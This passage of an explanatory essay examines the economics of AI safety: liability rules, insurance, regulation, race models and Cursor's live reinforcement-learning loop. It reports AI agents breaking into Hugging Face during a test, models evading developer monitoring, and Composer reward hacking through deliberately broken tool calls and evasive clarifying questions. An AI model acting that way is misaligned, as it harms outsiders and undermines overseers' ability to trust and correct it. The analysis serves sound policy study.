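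Both plans work only if near misses happen and hurt someone, because a near miss that hurts nobody leaves no one with a claim for damages. Weil concedes that developers who can be confident that such cases won't arise may rationally take too much risk with the catastrophe itself. A system that behaves well until it has enough power to do harm poses this problem. Weil also concedes that the cheapest ways of preventing small harms may do little to prevent large ones, though he sees no strong reason to expect either problem.

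### Making someone else watch

Hanson and Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance. Weil wants the required amount to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer sold it an affordable policy or its investors put up enough money instead. It would start paying for the risk on the day of release, and someone more cautious than its managers would have to agree that the risk was tolerable.

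Few developers would buy full liability insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a man with $30,000 who bought a $100,000 policy would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering losses he would never have had to pay. Making insurance compulsory solves that problem, and Shavell's model predicts the best level of care if insurers can see how careful the developer is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, it predicts no care at all, because the insurer pays for the accident and the premium stays the same whatever the developer does. An uninsured firm at least has its own assets at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such rules may keep firms with few assets out of activities they ought to be allowed to take up.

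Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect that for many AI risks, insurers will fail to judge how well a developer controls its models, because they have already failed to judge computer security. Companies didn't have to report most security incidents and kept them quiet, so insurers had little data. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed how well the safeguards worked, and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before. After an attack, insurers also sent in lawyers, who sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record came up in court. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could do better with self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent. An agent slipping past its developer's monitoring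 would be harder to see and rarer, so an insurer would need to know a lot about the model to price the risk.

Other AI developers know more about these risks than insurers do. Friedman therefore proposes that if one developer of the most advanced models causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the others should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a regulator could estimate from the developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue. Companies that might have to pay for one another's disasters would have a reason to share safety tools, agree on standards and watch each other.

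Suppose the $900 billion firm has competitors that could lose another $2.1 trillion between them. A one-point cut in the risk of the $5 trillion disaster is now worth $30 billion to the industry, up from $9 billion, but the firm that has to do the work still counts only its own $9 billion. The other $21 billion gives its competitors a reason to put pressure on it, so the plan works only if they can find out what the firm is doing and make it change. Competitors guard that kind of information. The measures Friedman suggests for setting each firm's share are mostly measures of size, and spending $2 billion on control wouldn't lower a developer's share.

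Friedman responds to the objection that firms will be careless if others share the bill. He would make the responsible firm spend everything it has before the others pay anything, or make it repay them later. He adds that this carelessness already exists because the public bears whatever a bankrupt firm can't pay. He accepts that the plan does nothing if courts rarely find AI companies liable.

### Fault or no fault

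Negligence law makes a company liable for harm only if it was careless, while strict liability covers any harm its activity causes. Hanson wants strict liability for the AI failures he worries about because nobody can say how much care is enough. The law already applies strict liability to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Weil agrees with Hanson and argues that negligence would only push developers to adopt existing safety practices, when they need an incentive to invent better ones.

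In Shavell's model, negligence can give a firm a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, which these arguments leave out. A firm that takes enough care owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes it less likely to owe damages. In the earlier example, a firm with $1.25 trillion to lose would spend the full $21.4 billion on care under negligence, even though it could cover only a quarter of the harm. The $900 billion firm would still find it cheaper to be careless. But this advantage depends on courts knowing the right amount of care, and no court knows that for AI. Weil's case for strict liability is therefore stronger than the model alone suggests, at least until the industry has standards that a judge can apply.

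Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that the developer was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its AI. Ball adds that software companies have mostly avoided liability by selling their products "as is" under contracts that customers can't negotiate, though he thinks this protection is starting to weaken. Such a contract binds only the customer, so it doesn't protect the developer against a stranger whose computers its agent has broken into.

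The developer may also be able to leave a deployer to pay for a loss. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect developers and providers to bear most of the liability when a system isn't capable enough or pursues goals of its own, and users to bear it when they misuse the system. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, modelled who should be liable when a professional, such as a doctor, relies on AI advice that may be false. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to improve the system's accuracy, which the doctor can't observe. Making the doctor liable is better only when it gets her to check the advice and her checking is essential. They also found that a more accurate system can make things worse, because the doctor may stop checking while checking is still worthwhile.

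### What developers could be made to pay for in late 2026

A growing number of lawsuits against AI developers concern injuries that users suffer or inflict. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve cases that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In coordinating the cases, the court did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), plaintiffs in four of the eight cases in the original coordination request accuse OpenAI of breaking a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

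In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists others in which the victim wasn't the user, including one by the widow of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University and one by a man who says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. In the case over 16-year-old Adam Raine's suicide, OpenAI denies responsibility and blames his misuse of the product.

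An earlier case, over a 14-year-old who killed himself after using chatbots made by Character Technologies, got further. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) traces it through a federal court in Florida. In 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed despite the company's request to dismiss the case, and she later refused to certify an appeal. The company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. Cases like these give a developer a reason to stop its chatbot from harming users or helping them to harm others, but they don't make the developer pay when an agent exceeds its authority without injuring anyone.

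A suit filed on 29 September 2026 concerns something much closer to loss of control. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI because the company's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. LASST argues that leaving outsiders with the cost of unsafe decisions is an unfair business practice, and wants an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers. An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that the suit was "completely without merit" (*OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident, which OpenAI will presumably contest.

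An injunction has an advantage over damages because it applies before a disaster, whether or not the company could pay for one. The day before, Florida's attorney general had asked for something more drastic, a court order temporarily stopping OpenAI from developing its technology further. More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked the company to preserve documents about the break-in, according to Axios.

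California Civil Code section 1714.46 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, so OpenAI can't defend itself there by saying that the agents acted on their own. Defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The rule removes a defense that would have become more useful as AI became harder to control.

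In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software and AI systems as products, and injured people have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was at fault. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release, so a company can't rely only on the safety of the version it tested. Bystanders can claim as well as customers, so the directive could cover a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot. It doesn't compensate companies, so a business in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it.

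Under the EU's AI Act, a company can be fined for poor control even if no one has been harmed. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control as one of them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the largest financial penalty in force for poor control itself. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion for neglecting that duty. If it thought it had an even chance of getting caught, avoiding the fine would be worth $750 million, as much as a one-point cut in the risk of a $75 billion disaster that it had to pay for.

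American state laws impose similar requirements with much smaller penalties. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, along with certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Schwarcz and Wolff approve of the law's emphasis on reporting, but note that it caps penalties at $1 million for major incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. At that maximum, cutting the probability of an incident by one percentage point saves the developer $10,000 in expected penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These laws may do more by creating a public record that customers, insurers and courts can use than through their penalties.

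In September 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation takes up managers' time and costs the companies legal fees, but it makes weak control more expensive only if it ends in an order or a settlement. The same month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment.

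Insurers have started to separate AI from other business risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued clauses for use from January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Since 2025, the start-up Armilla has sold separate policies, backed by some underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for businesses that face claims because an AI tool performed worse than expected. An exclusion leaves a deployer to pay for its own AI failures, which may make it choose its supplier more carefully. Armilla's policies put a price on tools that perform badly for their users, which buyers already had good reason to avoid.

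## How rivalry changes what developers spend on control

Liability, fines and insurance change what a developer loses when control fails, while competition puts a developer at a disadvantage for trying to prevent the failure. A developer that spends three months on testing gives its competitors three months to get ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* how this disadvantage can leave a whole industry with less safety than any company in it would like. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation.

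Askell and colleagues begin with a company certain to be first. Customers who can recognise a safer product will pay more for it, lawsuits make the company pay for some of the damage it does, and regulators penalise some of what lawsuits miss. The company keeps spending on safety as long as these pressures let it recover the money. They expect all of these pressures to be weaker for AI than for older products. Buyers often can't see a defect, and the harm often falls on other people, as it did with the school buses. The developer may not see the defect either. Nobody can reliably predict from a neural network's weights what it will do in every situation, so a company can overrate its own product in good faith and spend too little on safety. A regulator who knows no more than the company may be too strict or too lenient, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

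Safety work also uses engineers, computers and weeks that could have gone into finishing sooner. A company puts its next dollar wherever it earns most, and a race raises the return on speed. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, it lowers its rivals' chances of coming first, which gives them a reason to cut testing too. Askell and colleagues think this could go on until winning is barely worth the risk. The companies would then hold much the same places in the race as if they had all kept testing, but with more dangerous products. Economists call this a collective action problem. A price war also hurts every firm in it, but it benefits customers, while a race to cut testing may hurt the public even more than it hurts the firms.

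Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but use it as a worst case because the other motives of people at AI companies mostly favour caution.

### A three-month delay

The firm from the previous section had $900 billion to lose and could lower the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The work was worth $9 billion to the firm and cost $2 billion, so it went ahead. Suppose now that the work also delays the firm's next model by three months, and that rivals take $10 billion of its expected profit in that time. The condition for doing the work becomes

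*p* × min(*H*, *A*) > *c* + *ℓ*

where *ℓ* is the profit lost to rivals. The work now costs the firm $12 billion, which is more than $9 billion, so it skips the work. If every rival has to wait three months too, nobody overtakes anybody, *ℓ* falls to roughly zero, and the firm does the work after all.

For society, the work still prevents $50 billion of expected harm, and the $10 billion is mostly a transfer from the firm to its rivals. The prospect of losing its lead can therefore stop a firm from doing work that is well worth its cost to society.

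With two identical firms, each of which pays only for its own disasters, the first firm's gains in billions of dollars look like this:

| | Rival does the work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does the work | 7 | −3 |
| Firm skips it | 10 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm is $3 billion better off if it skips the work. The rival faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both skip the work, and each gives up the $7 billion it would have gained if both had done it.

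Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely, and most of them correspond to numbers in the table. Four are that companies gain a lot from cooperating (here $7 billion each), lose little if a rival cheats ($3 billion), gain little by cheating themselves (the $3 billion between 7 and 10), and suffer badly if everyone cheats. The fifth is trust, but trust alone makes no difference with these payoffs, because a firm that is certain its rival will do the work still earns more by skipping it. One of the payoffs has to change. If the delay cost the firm less than $7 billion, it would do the work whatever its rival did. It would also do so if buyers noticed the extra control and paid the firm over $3 billion more for it, which is roughly what Dario Amodei's "race to the top" requires.

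Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make them pay for more of their failures. Competition can still push safety down to the lowest level these pressures allow, but that level is higher than it would be without them.

### A race with one winner

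*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI and sell nothing along the way. Each of *n* teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

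A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains less ground by cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research at the time, since nobody knew how hard the problem was.) All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. It also makes a disaster slightly more likely in the cases where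 it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

and if that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's own recklessness does harm only if that team wins, and in a crowded race it probably won't.

Matters change when teams know more. If each team knows only its own skill, weak teams cut corners to make up for it and strong ones have less need to. If everyone's skill is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2, so that the widest possible gap in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution:

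| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk generally rises with enmity and the number of teams. It also generally rises with information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But extra teams make the race slightly safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Publishing every team's skill can also be safer than letting each team know only its own, when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and both *μ* and enmity at 0.5, publication lowers the risk from 78% to 67%.

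Every team in this model regards a disaster as a complete loss, even if a rival causes it. The judgment-proof problem doesn't arise, because no harm falls on outsiders whom the teams ignore, yet the teams still cut corners. Russell's robot makers had a similar stake in one another's standards, but Armstrong and colleagues show that such a stake may not be enough to stop them cutting corners when the prize for winning is large. However, the model leaves out almost everything else that the market argument relies on. It has no customers and no early failures to learn from, and the race ends permanently when one team wins. Askell and colleagues think AI development may have no finishing line, in which case companies race to stay ahead rather than to finish first. They expect much the same pressure in such a race if the companies are close together.

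Friedman's plan for shared liability depends on developers watching one another, so the finding about information matters for it. Developers can already tell from public test scores roughly how close their rivals are, and in this model that knowledge usually makes things worse. But the model concerns knowledge of rivals' skill. An auditor who reports on a company's precautions without revealing how capable its next AI system is would give rivals less reason to hurry.

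### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Developers might go too fast because they want to win, or because most of the harm they risk would fall on others. The distinction matters for policy because liability law deals only with the second reason. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two reasons.

In his model, three developers each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making more capable models. The race starts with a system that can do the engineering work of AI research and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys what all of them stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, developers that finish earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize. When the developers race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe.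 If they followed a common rule on how much computing power to devote to this research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

These figures come from a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The benefit of delay depends on the assumption that each month of safety research adds about the same amount of useful knowledge. Under this assumption, a year of research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds, so most of the danger disappears in 69 months. If safety research made no progress, a slower race could be more dangerous, because people would spend longer living with risky systems.

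Gan adds up the danger over the whole race into a cumulative hazard, which is about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower that total by 0.083, or about 6%. Developers who are impatient for profit and count only their own share of the hazard would refuse a month that lowered it by up to 0.0075, less than a tenth as much. The wish to beat the others has to account for the rest. So if real companies did race this fast towards such a large danger, disregard for their rivals' losses couldn't explain it alone. This doesn't show that real companies are so eager to win, because Gan sets the strength of that wish to make the developers choose the speed he has assumed.

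The extra risk has two causes, the contest between developers and the harm they ignore, and the share attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk. With a lower starting danger of 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%, and the ignored harm accounts for the larger share. Better liability rules would therefore help in either case, but they would leave much of the hurry in place.

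A developer that slows down alone doesn't achieve much, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also considers what would happen if every developer published its findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. He treats this as an ideal case because real companies publish late and keep a lot to themselves.

### Where competition increases spending on safety

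The competitors in these races don't have to satisfy customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the ordinary business that the market argument is about, where one developer supplies a language model to several competing deployers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

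The model has four stages:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using it.
3. Each deployer decides how much extra safety training to pay for.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Each of them looks ahead, so the developer, for instance, chooses its investment knowing how it will affect the fees. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

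*c* = *a* + *b* / (effective safety data)^*β*

Here *c* is the unit cost, *a* is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents when safety training is thin, and *β* sets how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. If *β* is 0.5, four times as much data halves it. The deployer's data counts in full because it comes from the deployer's own line of work. The developer's data is less relevant, so *n* of its examples count as *n*^*ρ*, with *ρ* between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth 100 of a travel agency's.

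A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it sell more. Some of the extra sales go to people who would otherwise have stayed at home, and the rest come from other agencies. The agency values both equally, but the industry gains nothing when a customer switches agencies. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. For example, with five deployers whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* at 0.5, each aims for about 76% more effective safety data than would be best for the industry's profits, but about 5% less than would be best for the firms and their customers together.

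This is the clearest support in economic theory for step 4 of the market argument, at least for deployers. But more competition doesn't always mean more safety. Extra deployers also divide the market, and a firm with fewer sales gains less from each reduction in its costs. With the same numbers, each deployer aims for about 22% less safety data when there are five deployers than when there are two.

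The developer's safety work is good value because it helps every deployer at once, but the developer is paid only through the fees it can negotiate. If it captures half of the benefit, it invests as though the work were half as useful. When *ρ* is 0.5 and the deployers pay a flat subscription and do some safety training of their own, the developer collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Together, the deployers would be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately and none wants to pay for safety that its competitors will also enjoy.

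In the main version of the model, only deployers bear the losses when something goes wrong. Tsoy also considers making the developer liable. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer raises its fees to cover it and nobody's investment changes. Adding new liability usually increases investment, unless most accidents are of a kind that more training can't prevent. A legal minimum standard also increases it, although a very strict one could make the business unprofitable and drive the developer out of the market.

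Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but excludes catastrophes. It assumes that collecting more safety data costs money but takes no extra time, so no developer can lose a lead by doing it. Tsoy also sketches a version with several developers, in which rivalry lowers their fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. That result would probably not hold if customers went to whoever released first. The race models and Tsoy's model are therefore compatible. Competition can lead developers to prevent most errors that would embarrass a business customer, such as a travel agency, while they rush tests for failures that the customer would never notice.

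### An experiment with a race

People may not behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

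A winner could still lose all the points from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up that gives the same game to language models, notes that Unsafe always earns more within a round and that its only disadvantage is this later risk.

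The players' incentives differed a lot between the groups. In the 90% group, two players would earn an average of 59 points each if both always chose Safe, and about 7 if both always chose Unsafe. But a player who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds against a Safe opponent would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of losing it, and could expect about 99 points. Players in that group therefore had a strong reason to agree on safety, but were also strongly tempted to cheat a little. In the 10% group, two players who always chose Unsafe would earn 61 points each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe, so it is hard to call choosing Unsafe in that group reckless.

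From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was practically zero (a standardised effect of 0.03, where researchers usually call 0.2 small). They had also predicted that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no sign that it did. They added the 10% group later, and it differed from the other two by a standardised effect of a little over 0.3.

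Their main conclusions come from analyses they hadn't planned. Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just done so, enough to turn an even chance into 70%. This is the pattern Askell and colleagues describe, where one company's corner-cutting gives the next a reason to follow. The planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout, gives weaker support. Among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after an opponent chose Unsafe, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

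The title's claim about falling behind has less support. After both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 26%, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a bigger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. In the simplest analysis, which made none of these distinctions, leaders were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were behind.

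Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't measure the effect of competition. Only the players themselves could get hurt, whereas real races are worrying because they can harm outsiders. This difference may make the players look more or less careful than a company would be. They were also playing for £2 against a stranger, without a company's board, legal department or customers. The most important result for the market argument is probably that, contrary to the prediction, raising the maximum penalty from 60% to 90% of a winner's chances made no visible difference. A larger *L* in step 3 therefore won't necessarily produce more care.

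### What a lead is worth

None of this work measures how much a developer gains by being ahead. Armstrong and colleagues assume the winner takes everything, Gan chooses a value that produces the speed he wants to explain, and the experiment fixes the prize at 100 points. In the worked example, the firm skips the control work if a three-month delay costs it more than $7 billion, which is less than 0.8% of what it has to lose. Whether real delays cost more than that depends mainly on how long the resulting loss lasts.

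Suppose the firm sells $50 billion a year, and a rival with a better model takes a fifth of its sales during the three-month delay. The firm loses $2.5 billion in revenue, and less than that in profit. If the customers come back when its model is ready, the delay costs well under $7 billion and the firm does the work. But if the delay permanently costs it 2% of its business, the firm loses about $18 billion of its value and won't do the work.

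When customers can switch easily, as step 4 of the market argument assumes, more of them leave during the delay, but they can return just as easily afterwards. The worst case for control is a fast-growing market in which new customers pick whichever product is best at the time and then stay with it for years, because a developer could win them by having the best product for only a few months.

Askell and colleagues argue that a company with an early lead may hold on to it by keeping its methods secret or patenting them, tying customers to its product, and buying up scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else does. But they also say the lead may not last, because a later company can learn from the first one's research and mistakes and has a better idea of what customers and regulators want. Google's search engine, for example, came years after the first ones. Some economists think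 that arriving late is more often an advantage than arriving first. Askell and colleagues accept that if first place in AI is worth little, companies have much less reason to cut back on safety, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases.

Leads may become more valuable as AI systems take over more of the work of AI research. In Gan's scenario, research goes ten times as fast at the end as at the start for the same computing power. A developer at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway and about three more to finish, so a company three months behind the winner is only halfway when the winner finishes. A three-month pause early on loses a company little ground, because it will have more computing power when it starts again. If the scenario is even roughly right, a delay for control work sets a developer back most in the last few months, when the danger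 is also greatest. In Gan's numbers, three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months.

A very large lead might make a developer more careful, since it can wait without being overtaken. Askell and colleagues cite research on endless technology races in which one company eventually gets so far ahead that the others stop threatening it. In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety also rises in step with its lead. The race is most dangerous when the top few companies are close together. But a large lead has a drawback for buyers, because those who dislike the leader's product have no alternative.

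### Can regulation end the race?

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to the bottom happen in particular industries and that regulation has ended them before. The worked example supports them, because a rule that makes every rival wait brings the firm's cost back down from $12 billion to $2 billion, and the firm then does the work willingly. It might also lobby for the rule, much as Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition, a case Askell and colleagues describe.

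Most safety regulation requires companies to take certain precautions but doesn't limit how fast they work. The White House accord of September 2026 takes the same approach to AI. In Gan's model, this doesn't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as before. Even if every developer had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to 54%. Those figures depend on Gan's assumption that safety knowledge mainly takes time. If it mainly takes money and computing power, this requirement would lower the risk much more.

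Regulators also need time to act. Steamboats and meatpackers did harm for decades before effective rules arrived, and the same products were still there to regulate. Askell and colleagues point out that if AI advances very quickly, courts and regulators may react too late, and companies will have fewer chances to learn to trust one another. Two companies that expect to compete for thirty years can punish each other for cheating, so each has a reason to keep its word. If both think the next two years will decide the contest, the threat of later retaliation does little to deter cheating.

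A rule also has to bind every company that could take the lead, including those in other countries. If a national rule delays American developers by three months and a foreign competitor takes the $10 billion, the American developers face the same competitive pressure as before, and they will tell their government so. Companies can also threaten to leave, but this may not weaken standards. Some of the research that Askell and colleagues cite finds that competition and cooperation between governments can make regulation stricter.

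## How an AI product keeps training after release

Safety tests, audits and the rules that require them are based on the assumption that the tested model is the one people will use. This is true for most AI products. The developer trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it, and after that nothing a customer types can change it. The developer may save customers' complaints, but it uses them to train the next version, which it can test before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts this with continuous training, in which the weights keep changing while people use the product.

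A chatbot can remember its user's name without continuous training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude keeps notes on earlier chats in a separate database and looks them up, while its weights stay the same. Someone can delete a note that is wrong, but nobody has a reliable way to delete a single lesson from the weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the difference continuous training makes with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. If its developer freezes it in January, it has no information about a code library released in March, and it keeps repeating a mistake no matter how often a team corrects it. With continuous training, each suggestion that a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects shifts the weights a little, so by its sixth month CodeBot differs from the version the testers saw. Customers have good reasons to prefer an assistant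 that keeps improving. Step 5 of the market argument is the claim that profit will also keep such a product under control.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor sells a code editor in which an AI agent called Composer writes and changes programs on request. In March 2026 four of its staff, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains Composer on its customers' work. (RL is reinforcement learning.) The loop has five steps:

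1. Cursor puts the current checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, into service, and its software records how people respond to what Composer does.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from these sessions and turns the users' responses into reward signals.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the weights in light of those rewards, and adjusts them.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including its own CursorBench, to see whether anything has got significantly worse.
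5. If the results are good, it deploys the new checkpoint and starts again.

A full cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions of Composer in a day. It moves this quickly partly because each reward applies to a choice made by one checkpoint, and once the weights change, that checkpoint is no longer in service. Jackson and colleagues write that training on such stale data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor uses real customers because people are harder to simulate than computers.

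Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish the starting rates or the number of users. If the figures are relative changes, and 10% of follow-up messages had been dissatisfied before, the new rate would be about 9.7%.

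The gains are small, but a company that could add another few percent every month would soon have a much better product. All three figures measure how well Composer served the user, not whether it kept to what the user had authorised or how easily someone could stop it.

### Two faults in the reward

Training on live users also produced reward hacking, in which a model's score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

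Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer had made an invalid call. If a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and Composer would succeed at a hard task one time in five, then a proper attempt earns −0.6 points on average, while a broken call receives no score. Training therefore discouraged proper attempts at such tasks but not broken calls, and Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting a broken call as a failure, so in the example it would earn −1, which is worse than the average for a proper attempt.

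In the other case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's changes to the code, so Composer could avoid losing points by not making any. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions were presumably useful, but the reward never favored an edit over another question, and the share of sessions with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward.

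Jackson and colleagues think that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and object when it isn't, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is a good argument for step 5, because it means every customer checks the model's work. But it holds only if the reward captures what users want, as they say themselves. Both faults were also easier to catch because they got in the user's way. If Composer had taken a shortcut that finished the job but left a security hole, and the user hadn't noticed, the edit would have stayed in the code and counted as a success.

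Domingos argued that a system can improve with experience while its goal stays the same. Cursor's goal stayed the same, but training optimizes a reward that only approximates the goal, and Cursor's staff had to rewrite that reward twice. Composer stayed useful because people monitored the editing rate and had the authority to change the reward.

### How far other developers have gone

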